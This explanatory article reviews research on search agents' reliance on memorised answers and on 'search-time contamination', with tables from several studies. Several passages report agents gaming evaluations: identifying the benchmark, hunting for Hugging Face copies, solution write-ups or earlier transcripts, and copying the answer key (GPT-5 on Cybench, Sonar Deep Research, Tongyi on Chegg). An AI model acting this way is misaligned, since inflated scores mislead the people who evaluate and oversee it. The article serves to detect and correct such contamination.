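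| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did much worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool. The team interprets this as a sign of intrinsic knowledge dependence. They think agents search for support for their guesses and, when they find none, neither fall back on the guess nor develop a better lead.

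But the result is strange if the agents depend on memory, because the remembered answers should still have been available. Distraction is a serious alternative explanation, since the index still contained "hard negatives", documents that look relevant to a question but don't help answer it. An agent that reads many of these may settle on a wrong candidate or reasonably conclude that its first guess was wrong. Neither outcome reveals much about how the agent searches when good evidence is available.

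The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the default search prompt told agents to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered "Malfunkshun" but found nothing to support it could follow the search prompt by declining to answer, and the scoring would count this as a failure.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) provide some evidence that unhelpful documents have this effect. They gave four open models passages that were probably on topic but did not contain the answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question. Gemma 4 declined to answer 57.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% when it had no passages. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 41.8% and 2.0%. The other two models hardly changed: gpt-oss declined about 30% of the time in both conditions, and Nemotron almost never did. The conditions don't match exactly, because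 every run without passages included a suggested answer in the conversation, while some runs with passages did not.

These figures are also limited as evidence about remembered answers. Pagadala and colleagues used only questions that a model had got wrong in a closed-book test, so declining to answer was usually an improvement. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, an agent that was equally cautious would have lost its correct guesses.

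*DeepStress* shows that when search returns nothing relevant, agents fail in different ways that an accuracy score does not distinguish. In its tests, all the relevant documents for a mixture of HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus questions were replaced with irrelevant ones. GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort declined to answer 44% of the time, up from 14%. At high effort, it used all 100 of its allowed tool calls in 70% of runs, up from 32%. Search-R1 mostly gave wrong answers, and its error rate rose from about 20% to 79%.

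However, bad documents don't always displace a remembered answer. When every relevant document contained false information, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, only slightly fewer than the 66% it answered correctly with no documents. Its knowledge of HotpotQA's well-known facts is presumably firmer than most models' guesses about BrowseComp.

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should keep a guess it cannot verify. *LiveBrowseComp* says that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing. The reliability score in *DeepStress*, by contrast, gives full credit for declining to answer when none of the retrieved documents are relevant. The better policy depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

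The experiment shows that agents often don't keep a correct guess after a fruitless search. It is much weaker evidence that agents normally search to confirm their guesses. A new version could give the same instructions in both conditions, use a search tool that returns no results, and count declined answers separately. This would help distinguish a dependence on confirmation from distraction and caution.

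### Where the queries come from

The third diagnostic examines how agents search more directly, by tracing where each query's key information first appeared. The team classified a query as model-originated if that information appeared in the model's own reasoning before it appeared in any retrieved document. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the proportion rose above 60% later in the search, even though the agents had more retrieved material to draw on by then.

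After an agent retrieved supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, ranging from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. These low rates may overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because an agent has little reason to mention a second document that repeats what it found in the first.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests, uses a simpler measure. It calculates what share of the words in a query that were not in the previous query appear in documents the agent has already retrieved. Suppose an agent searches for "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release" and then for "Andrew Wood earlier band". The second query has four new words. If the retrieved article contains "Andrew", "Wood" and "band" but not "earlier", the share is 75%. An agent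 that already knew Wood's name would get the same result, so the measure can't show whether the agent read the name in the article or remembered it.

The *LiveBrowseComp* method does better here because it would detect if Wood's name came up in the model's reasoning before the article did. But it classifies very different queries as model-originated, such as searching for "Malfunkshun" to confirm a guess and deciding to look through the catalogues of Seattle record labels.

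A strong objection is that forming a hypothesis and checking it is a good way to search, and sometimes the only way. *Keep It InMind* (2026), which tests how agents use stored information about their users, gives the example of a cat owner who asks about lilies. Lilies are toxic to cats, but a search of the user's stored information for dangers from lilies finds nothing, because the relevant note mentions only the cat. The agent has to make the connection itself and then search for whether the user has a cat. BrowseComp questions often require something similar, since they give clues but no obvious name to look up.

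The objection about query counts is correct, since an agent can search very well even when a high share of its queries are model-originated. It matters more whether the agent revises its guess when the evidence goes against it, and the results on this are mixed.

Some agents persist too long with a failing approach. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that when people searching document collections got nowhere with their first queries, they quickly changed strategy, while agents often just reworded the queries. *LiveBrowseComp* reports the same habit. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that linked a BrowseComp question's clues to Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic without any evidence, and kept collecting information about them even after finding facts that contradicted the question.

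On the other hand, Pagadala and colleagues found that a wrong guess usually didn't determine the model's final answer. Before the model started searching, they put one of its own wrong answers into the conversation as a tentative suggestion. Qwen3.5 then gave that answer 10% of the time, up from 2% without the suggestion, and Nemotron gave it 21% of the time, up from 3%. An agent that searched only to confirm its guesses would have repeated the wrong answer far more often.

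Suggesting the correct answer raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 46% and Nemotron's from 13% to 34%. Both models still got more than half the questions wrong, although the supporting documents were available in the collection. Both are fairly small and had a limit of 20 rounds of tool use, so stronger agents might confirm correct suggestions more reliably.

Sang and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between using memory to decide where to search and using it to support the answer. They turned 1,350 runs by five agents into graphs that link each query and the final answer to the evidence behind them. They counted content with no visible source as prior knowledge, then combined prior-knowledge use with two other graph features into a score for separating correct runs from incorrect ones.

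The score's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. When the score counted prior knowledge only where it contributed to the final answer, the AUC was 0.840 on one benchmark and 0.856 on another. Counting prior knowledge anywhere in the run lowered these to 0.777 and 0.769. Unverified memory is thus a better warning sign of an error when the answer depends on it than when it only prompts a search. This fits the hypothesis-testing view, provided that the agent completes the test.

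### Whether an assistant should use what it knows

A further objection is that users want correct answers and don't care whether the model remembered them. An assistant that ignored its own knowledge would be slower and probably less accurate. In the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, the correct suggestion reduced Qwen3.5's average number of searches from 15.2 to 13.3 and raised its accuracy. On this view, the total score is what matters, and a high closed-book score is an advantage.

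That is a good argument for using the total score to choose an assistant for questions like BrowseComp's. But unless the developer also publishes the closed-book score, the total is a poor guide for someone who wants to search a company's internal files or find out what happened last week, because the model's memory will contain few of those answers. MiniMax could have got as many as 44.5 of its 73.0 points on BrowseComp from memory, whereas every model's closed-book accuracy was below 2% on *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions about recent events.

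## Answers found on the web during the test

HotpotQA is public, so searching for the exact wording of its Mother Love Bone question may bring up a copy of the dataset that lists the answer, "Malfunkshun". An agent can then answer the question even if its model knows nothing about Seattle rock and never learns who Andrew Wood was.

Han and colleagues named this problem search-time contamination. Under their full definition, it occurs when retrieved material contains clues to a question's answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". In the abstract of their conference paper, they define it more narrowly, as retrieving a source that contains the test question, or a near-duplicate, together with its answer. Both definitions cover a copy of the dataset, but they differ on whether some less obvious pages count.

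A training cut-off does not stop a model from finding answers on the web during a test. When an agent opens a page, the harness adds the page's text to the model's context window, and the model can copy an answer from there without any change to its weights. A model that finished training in January can therefore copy an answer that was posted in March for a benchmark published in February. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, made the same point in late 2025 when it described cheating in its own evaluations.

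Closed-book tests cannot detect this kind of leakage because the model has no access to web search during them. The leakage can also grow as copies of a benchmark spread online, so an unchanged model may score higher a year after the benchmark's release than in the first week.

### How answer keys become searchable

The most obvious source of leaked answers is a copy of the dataset. Some benchmark developers restrict downloads from Hugging Face, but anyone with access can re-upload the files without the restriction. Pang and colleagues published transcripts of agents finding such copies. One agent reasoned that a Hugging Face record might contain the answer, opened it, found the answer repeated in three fields, and wrote that the dataset gave the answer directly. Another guessed that its question came from a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, looked for the benchmark's raw data file, and found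 the question and answer there.

Research papers also leak answers, because researchers often print an example question to show how a system succeeded or failed. In one of the transcripts, an agent opened a conference paper after stating that its goal was to find the "ground truth answer" to its question. Another agent found a case study that gave the answer and described how an earlier system had reached it on its second attempt. Attempts to fix a benchmark can also expose its answers. A GitHub user reported a misspelled BrowseComp answer, and any agent that opened the report could read the correct spelling.

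Exam questions circulate on forums and study sites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six medical benchmarks, several of which consist of exam questions. They list Quizlet, Course Hero and Scribd among the suspicious sites. In one run, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found its question on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted the posted answer. Such sites sometimes list the answer options in a different order than the benchmark does, which can mislead an agent for a turn or two before it corrects itself.

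CAISI found that models also looked up answers online on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the solver has to recover a secret string. The challenges come from past competitions, and competitors often post write-ups of their solutions. GPT-5 downloaded one of these write-ups, searched it for text in the format of the secret string, and submitted what it found. In a review of 40 tasks, CAISI found three successes of this kind by GPT-5 and one by o3.

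Transcripts of earlier agents are a newer source of leaked answers. Pang and colleagues describe an agent that opened a log on Hugging Face and found a previous agent's final answer and a note on whether it was correct. A full transcript can also include the queries and evidence that led to the answer, so an agent that copies from one may appear to have done a proper search.

Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open-source agents publish complete transcripts so that others can check them for contamination, and they released the logs of their own experiments. But they also warn that published logs can spread the benchmark beyond its original source.

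### Three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks

Han and colleagues ran their main experiment in May and June 2025 with three agents from the AI search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because it let them block websites, limit searches to chosen websites and filter pages by date.

The researchers tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted an attempt as contaminated if any source's web address contained "huggingface" and a version of the benchmark's name. The table shows the number of contaminated attempts, excluding attempts that failed for technical reasons.

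| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) |
| GPQA | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

Han and colleagues summarise these results as about 3% of questions. That figure is fair for Humanity's Last Exam, but the rate across all nine combinations is 2.1%, because SimpleQA accounts for half of the attempts. The GPQA figures count attempts, and the team ran every question four times, so Sonar Pro's 42 contaminated attempts could come from as few as 11 questions.

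The team then compared each agent's accuracy on contaminated and uncontaminated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher with a leaked copy, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. In one example, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, compared it with the one in a Hugging Face copy, and used the copy's answer instead.

On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. Sonar Deep Research gained only 1.3 points. Han and colleagues say the perfect scores are not a statistically significant improvement, because there were few contaminated questions and the agents were already close to 100%. The result is borderline, since an agent that is right 93% of the time would get 52 questions in a row right about 2% of the time by luck. But even if the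 7-point difference is real, it adds less than a tenth of a point to the SimpleQA score.

On GPQA, the agents did no better with a leaked copy, and sometimes slightly worse.

### The same questions with Hugging Face blocked

These comparisons could mislead because the contaminated questions may be easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

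This is the best evidence in the paper that agents benefit from leaked copies, because it compares the same questions with and without them. It may understate the benefit, since agents could still find copies on other sites. The rerun also showed that Sonar Deep Research did worse on GPQA without access to Hugging Face, an effect the simpler comparison had missed. Perhaps it had found copies mainly for harder questions, and the copies had only raised its accuracy on those questions to about its usual level.

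However, the effect on the total score is small. If accuracy fell by 15 points on the 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam questions that were contaminated, the total score would fall by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on this benchmark, citing o3's lead of only 2.2 points over o4-mini. Half a point would not reverse that result, but it could change the order of two nearly tied systems.

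### Five search conditions

The team ran the agents under five search conditions to look for leaks beyond Hugging Face. The paper charts the scores, and the table below describes the general pattern for Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA.

| Condition | What the agent could retrieve | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Default | any page | highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | any page outside Hugging Face | slightly below default |
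| Date cut-off | pages dated before the benchmark's release | below default, but well above no search |
| Only Hugging Face | pages on Hugging Face | well below the date cut-off condition |
| No search | nothing | far below default |

Compared with no search, the default condition roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. GPQA scores hardly differed between conditions, which suggests that the agents didn't need web pages, leaked or otherwise, to answer most of the questions they got right.

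Agents scored low when only Hugging Face was available, even though the site hosted copies of the answer keys. They evidently could not reliably find the right row, since an agent that could would have scored close to 100%. Newer agents may be better at this, so the contamination rates from 2025 are a poor guide to what a current agent would find.

The date cut-off is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues set it to one day before each benchmark's release, assuming that the questions can be answered without later information. Scores were consistently lower than in the default condition, particularly visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that pages published after the release, such as copies and commentary, contributed to the default scores.

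Removing copies could explain the drop, but so could removing ordinary pages. For example, the cut-off would exclude a good encyclopedia article on the subject if it was written after the benchmark came out. The cut-off also gives the agent fewer pages to search, which could lower its score even if no page contained leaked answers. The filter relies on dates in Perplexity's index, so it may let through undated pages. The result therefore shows that newer pages helped, but not how many of them contained leaked answers.

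### What the address check missed

The detector checked only Hugging Face web addresses, so it could not detect a paper, study site or blog post that printed a question with its answer. It would also miss a copy on Hugging Face with an unrelated name. The code printed in the paper is case-sensitive, so it would miss a copy of Humanity's Last Exam labelled "HLE" rather than "hle".

It could also raise false alarms. For example, it would count a Hugging Face dataset about athletes as a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, because "athlete" contains the letters "hle". Wang and colleagues raise a more likely problem: a benchmark page may not show the answers, since some uploaders keep questions and answers in separate places.

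Even when a page shows the answer, the agent may not have needed it. In one transcript from Pang and colleagues, an agent recognised that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a record with the answer. Its final answer matched the record, but the agent had found the same answer in independent sources earlier in the run. A contamination rate therefore counts exposures to an answer key, including some that do not change the score.

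Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those companies' own search tools. The agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that the tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, the low rate is due to the tools rather than to the models avoiding answer keys.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They gave models a web browser for AssistantBench, a set of everyday web research tasks, and found eight cases in which an agent came across a reference answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The agents didn't always use the answers they found. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset but carried on without it. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper but still tried to solve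 the task itself.

Contamination can occur even when a model avoids Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues later found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions.

### Source articles, paraphrases and news stories

Suppose an agent working on the Mother Love Bone question finds the Wikipedia article on *Return to Olympus*, the kind of article that HotpotQA's question writers worked from. The article contains the answer, but it would exist even if nobody had created HotpotQA, so it is not contamination under Han and colleagues' full definition.

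Wang and colleagues, by contrast, treat it as a leak when an agent finds the article used to write a question, and they place this in the middle of three levels of severity. They argue that such an article narrows the search and lets the agent skip the reasoning the test was meant to require.

Whether an answer found online counts as leakage depends on what the test measures. PubMedQA asks "yes", "no" or "maybe" questions about medical studies, and models normally receive the study's abstract without its conclusion so that they have to interpret the results. An agent that finds the published abstract online may simply read the researchers' conclusion and skip the reasoning being tested. If the test measures whether an agent can find medical evidence, however, the agent should retrieve that abstract.

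The reported contamination rate can depend heavily on what counts as contamination. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, an agent whose search service appears to draw on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. They found no contamination on 100 medical exam questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, they report a rate of 78% in the main text and 65 out of 100 in an appendix. Someone testing Valyu's ability to search the medical literature could reasonably count many of those cases as successes.

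In HotpotQA, finding the source paragraphs is part of the task in the full wiki setting but can count as leakage in the distractor setting. BrowseComp is a clearer case, because agents are supposed to find a supporting page.

Pages that paraphrase a question are harder to classify. The table applies three possible rules to several kinds of page. The first is Han and colleagues' full definition, which covers any clue derived from the test. The second is their narrower description, which covers the question or a near-duplicate, with its answer. The third comes from the instructions Wang and colleagues gave a language model that checked pages for leaked answers. It requires a page to contain long passages of the question's exact wording and an explicit answer.

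| Page the agent finds | Clue derived from the test | Question or near-duplicate, with answer | Exact question, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the dataset | yes | yes | yes |
| Wikipedia article behind the question | no | no | no |
| Reworded copy of the test question and answer | yes | yes | no |
| Independent music quiz that asks the same thing | no | yes | no |
| Exam question posted before the benchmark existed | no | yes | yes |
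| Correction that gives the answer but not the question | yes | no | no |

The exact-wording rule produces few false alarms but misses translated or reworded copies, which can be just as useful to an agent. The narrower description from Han and colleagues includes those copies, but it also includes a music quiz written by someone who didn't know about HotpotQA.

For a test of search, I think the full definition is the most useful of the three. The music quiz is part of the web that the agent is supposed to search, and a person with the same question would be glad to find it. The quiz makes the question too easy, which is a good reason to drop the question, but finding it isn't cheating. For a test of medical reasoning, the origin of the page matters much less. An old exam page with the answer spoils the question as much as a copy of the benchmark does, and a date cut-off would not remove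 the exam page.

A useful standard from CAISI is that an agent should not have information that would be unavailable in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. That usually rules out answer keys, because most people who ask a search agent for help have questions for which nobody has published one. One could still argue that an agent that finds the answer key has searched well, and Pang and colleagues accept that using such material may be fine in everyday use.

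A news story about a benchmark can leak answers. For example, if a journalist explains HotpotQA by quoting its question about Mother Love Bone and giving the answer, Malfunkshun, the story contaminates only that question. A story that reports only scores leaks no answers, but it could still help an agent recognise that it is taking a test and learn the benchmark's name, which is enough to start looking for the dataset.

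## Detecting copied answers and measuring their effect on scores

Han and colleagues' address check counts how often an agent retrieves a page that looks like a copy of the benchmark. Determining whether the agent copied an answer requires more of the transcript, including the text of the pages it opened. Measuring how much copying raised the score also requires an estimate of what the agent would have scored without the copy.

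### Three checks on a transcript

Wang and colleagues sort leaks into three levels of severity and look for each level with a different method. They check the transcript one turn at a time, where a turn consists of one round of reasoning, one search or page visit, and the result.

The mildest level is benchmark metadata leakage, in which the search results include a web address associated with a benchmark. A program compares each address with a list of patterns that includes benchmark names, sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Quizlet, and ordinary words such as "quiz", "question" and "test". A match counts even if the agent didn't open the page.

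The researchers treat such an address as a sign that the agent is looking for the benchmark. This is weak evidence because the search engine chooses the results, and an agent that searches for the symptoms in an exam question will probably get exam sites even if it isn't looking for them. The list is also very broad. If the program accepts a match anywhere in an address, an address containing "testosterone" counts because the word begins with "test".

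Question-context leakage means a page contains the question's wording or its specific context, but not the answer. To detect it, the program finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length. Suppose the question about Mother Love Bone is 20 words long. If length is counted in words for simplicity, a forum post that repeats 18 of them in a row has a ratio of 0.9, while an encyclopedia article that shares only the band's name has a ratio of 0.15. The measure is fragile, since changing one word near the middle of a full copy lowers the ratio to about 0.5. The definition also covers the article someone used to write the question, but the check would usually miss it because such an article rarely repeats the question's wording.

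The most serious level is explicit answer leakage, where a page contains both the question and its answer. To detect it, the researchers give a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the question, the reference answer and the text the agent retrieved. The judge applies the exact-wording rule described earlier, so it doesn't count a similar exam question about a patient of a different age, or a medical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

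The team compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, 37 of the 39 turns the judge reported were real leaks, a precision of about 95%. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for the same exams, all the reported leaks were real (100% precision), and the judge reported 83.3% of the real leaks (recall).

The recall figure is based on very few cases. The judge reported only ten leaked turns in all of Medbullets, so 83.3% must mean that it found either 5 of 6 or 10 of 12. The true recall could plausibly be little more than half. Since the judge makes few false reports and misses an unknown number of leaks, its counts are best treated as minimums.

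### Six medical question sets

The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose full transcripts are available. The researchers ran it on six sets of medical and scientific questions. For two of these, MMLU and MedMCQA, they used only the longer half of the questions, because short questions are more likely to need only recall. HLE-149 is a set of 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The accuracy figures in the table combine subgroups that the paper lists separately.

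| Question set | Questions | With a suspicious address | With an explicit answer | Accuracy with an explicit answer | Accuracy on all other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 97% | 91% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 98% | 95% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 95% | 85% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 74% | 40% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 100% | 23% |
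| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 89% | 76% |

Suspicious addresses are common, but explicit answers are rare in every set except MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers suggest that older sets leak more because websites have had longer to copy them. That fits MedMCQA but explains little about the other sets, since MedQA is the oldest of the six and its rate is close to that of Medbullets, which is five years newer.

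Only explicit answers were associated with higher accuracy on every set. Questions with a suspicious address had higher accuracy than the rest on four sets and lower accuracy on two. On MedXpertQA, accuracy was still 44% on questions with a suspicious address but no detected leak, compared with 38% on those with no warning sign. With well over 2,000 questions, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge may have missed some leaks, or the questions that bring up exam sites may be easier to research.

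Finding a question online without its answer was often associated with lower accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent got 62% right in these cases and 84% when it found only a suspicious web address. This is probably because agents stop early when they find an easy answer, so those still searching when they come across an unanswered copy are mostly working on hard questions. Reading the question a second time is unlikely to do that much harm.

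Wang and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing HLE-149. The figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no warning sign (20.8%). But copied answers cannot explain a gap that large. The judge found explicit answers for only three questions, which would add 2.0 points to the score even if the agent would otherwise have missed all three. Most of the gap comes from the 66 questions whose only warning sign was a suspicious address. The agent got 18 of those right (27%), compared with 16 of the 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

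MedMCQA provides better evidence of an effect. Leaving out its 507 questions with explicit answers lowers the agent's accuracy by about 2.5 points. Search raised the MedMCQA score by 14.9 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%, so copied answers probably explain a modest part of the gain. This estimate assumes that leaked questions are about as hard as the others, which nobody has checked. The same calculation gives an effect of 0.4 points or less on MedQA, MMLU, MedXpertQA and Medbullets.

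### How soon a correct answer follows a leak

An agent often has a tentative answer before it finishes, so the researchers also compared its answers just before and after each leak. On MedQA, 8% of answers were correct before the agent found an explicit answer, and 90% one turn later. On MedMCQA, the share rose from 19% to 79%.

These jumps look more dramatic than they are, because the researchers count a turn with no answer as wrong. Much of the rise may come from agents that had not yet answered. The same rule could explain why accuracy on MedQA fell from 48% to 31% after a suspicious address appeared, since an agent that has just received search results will often open a page next instead of answering.

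Survival analysis makes fuller use of the timing. Medical statisticians developed it to study how long patients live after treatment, but it can be used to study the time until any event. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and time is measured in turns.

The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer on a given turn if it has not reached one before. Wang and colleagues use a Cox model, which has the form

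h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃).

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at turn t when no leak has occurred. Each x represents one level of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once a leak at that level occurs. Fitting the model to the transcripts gives estimates of the βs. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which the hazard is multiplied after the leak, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

On MedQA, the hazard ratio for an explicit answer was 4.21. If an agent had a 5% chance of reaching a correct answer on its next turn, the leak would raise that to about 21%. Across the six sets, the ratio ranged from 2.20 on Medbullets to 8.92 on HLE-149. The HLE-149 figure comes from three questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32, so the ratio appears to be above 1 but its size is very uncertain. The interval for Medbullets just includes 1.

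The ratio for suspicious addresses was below 1 on five of the six sets, which would mean that correct answers came more slowly after such an address appeared. Question difficulty alone could produce this pattern, because a hard question takes more turns and each extra search is another chance for an exam site to appear in the results. The ratios for question context were below 1 on four sets and above 1 on two, and most were too uncertain to interpret.

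On four of the five sets with enough data to test, finding the question without its answer made the agent 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at each later turn. A query that brings up one copy of a question tends to bring up others, some of which include the answer. A harness could therefore stop a run or mark it for review when the agent finds the question, before it reaches the answer key.

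The survival analysis lacks a comparison with legitimate pages. An agent that opens a good article on the right disease will also tend to answer correctly soon afterwards, and the hazard ratio for opening such an article might be just as high. The analysis shows that correct answers follow leaks quickly, but not how many of those questions the agent would have got right anyway.

### Sixty leaks and two extra correct answers

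Leaked answers can add little to the score of a model that already answers most questions correctly. Gemini Deep Research encountered leaked answers for 60 of 100 MedQA questions and scored 99% with search and 97% without. All of its searching, including the leaked pages, therefore added only two correct answers. Step Deep Research, another commercial agent, encountered leaked answers for nine of the same 100 questions and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

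Neither difference is distinguishable from chance on 100 questions. Gemini's underlying model scored 97% closed-book, so it evidently knew nearly all the material, and leaks could correct only about three wrong answers. The closed-book score and the 60% rate each show that Gemini's MedQA score is worthless as a measure of search.

For these commercial agents, the researchers had only the final answers, summaries and URLs of visited pages. They compared the questions with the text of those pages and then confirmed the matches by hand. This can show that Gemini opened a page containing the answer, but not whether the page changed Gemini's answer.

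### A formula for inflation

Four numbers describe the situation. Let L be the share of questions on which the agent meets a leak, a its accuracy on those questions, b its accuracy on the same questions with the leaks blocked, and r its accuracy on all the others. The published score is

L × a + (1 − L) × r,

and the score with leaks blocked is

L × b + (1 − L) × r.

Subtracting one from the other removes the questions without leaks:

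inflation = L × (a − b).

A high leak rate therefore has little effect on the score if the agent can solve the questions without the leaks, as Gemini could. The formula assumes that blocking the leaks leaves r unchanged. Using it also requires rerunning the leaked questions, because a transcript can provide L and a but not b.

Pang and colleagues did such reruns for five open agents on BrowseComp in their *Glasseek* audit of October 2026. A program first looked for queries and page requests aimed at benchmark sites, such as addresses containing "browsecomp" or "huggingface". A judge model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the question, and a run counted as leaked only if both checks flagged it. The defences blocked pages on known benchmark hosts, along with addresses and queries containing benchmark names. They also stopped agents from reading answer files stored on the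 computer that ran the test, which can leak answers without a web search.

| Agent | Leak rate (L) | Leaked questions, open access (a) | Leaked questions, blocked (b) | L × (a − b) | Overall score, before and after blocking | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 | 71.3 → 70.8 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.2 | 64.2 → 64.1 | 0.1 |
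| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 | 70.2 → 69.6 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.5 | 68.6 → 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 | 63.4 → 58.3 | 5.1 |

For Agents-A1, the formula gives 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5) = 5.1 points, which matches the drop reported in the audit. It also matches the reported drops for the other agents, except XYZ-Aquila-mini, where the difference of 0.2 points is slightly too large to be due to rounding.

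The leak rate alone is a poor predictor of how many points a model loses when copied answers are removed. BigBang-V1 encountered leaks more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost about the same number of points, because it could still solve three quarters of its leaked questions without the copies. Agents-A1 had the highest leak rate and also did worst on its leaked questions without the copies. These two results may be related, because an agent that cannot find the supporting evidence is likely to search longer, which gives it more chances to find a copy.

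The correction did not change the order of the five agents relative to one another, but it moved the researchers' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, ahead of Agents-A1. Glasseeker scored 61.6% with the defences on. Agents-A1's published score was 1.8 points higher, a lead small enough to be chance on 1,266 questions, and its corrected score is 3.3 points lower than Glasseeker's. Pang and colleagues thus had something to gain from the audit, though they have released their code and anyone can repeat it.

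### Legitimate pages lost to blocking

A block can also remove pages needed for legitimate research. Blocking GitHub, for example, would hide extensive documentation and project history as well as copies of benchmarks. Filtering by benchmark name is even riskier when the name has other meanings. GAIA, one of the benchmarks Pang and colleagues used to test their agents, shares its name with a space telescope and a Greek goddess, so a filter that rejected every URL containing "gaia" would hide good sources on both.

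If that happens, b is too low and the formula overstates the inflation. Suppose Agents-A1 solved 46.5% of its leaked questions with the defences on, but would have solved 56.5% if they had removed only the copies. The inflation would then be 3.9 points, and the other 1.1 points would come from the filter removing more than the copies.

If the filters removed useful pages, the agents' scores on questions without leaks should fall too, and the overall drop should be larger than L × (a − b). The actual drop matches L × (a − b) almost perfectly, but a complete rerun of 1,266 questions would normally shift a score by several tenths of a point through chance alone. Agreement this close suggests that the researchers reran only the leaked questions and kept the old results for the rest. If so, the two figures would match whether or not the filters removed useful pages.

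A fair check would run the leak-free questions several times with the filters on and several times with them off. Blocking only the pages that reviewers have confirmed as leaks would do less damage than blocking whole sites, but it would leave undiscovered copies available.

### Anthropic's corrected scores

Developers with access to their own transcripts can make such targeted corrections. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after an improved detector found cases of what the company calls "unintended solutions". The new figures are in each model's *System Card* (2026).

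| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Cases flagged | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | marked wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | rerun without the leaks; 8 still solved |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | marked wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | rerun without the leaks; 5 still solved |

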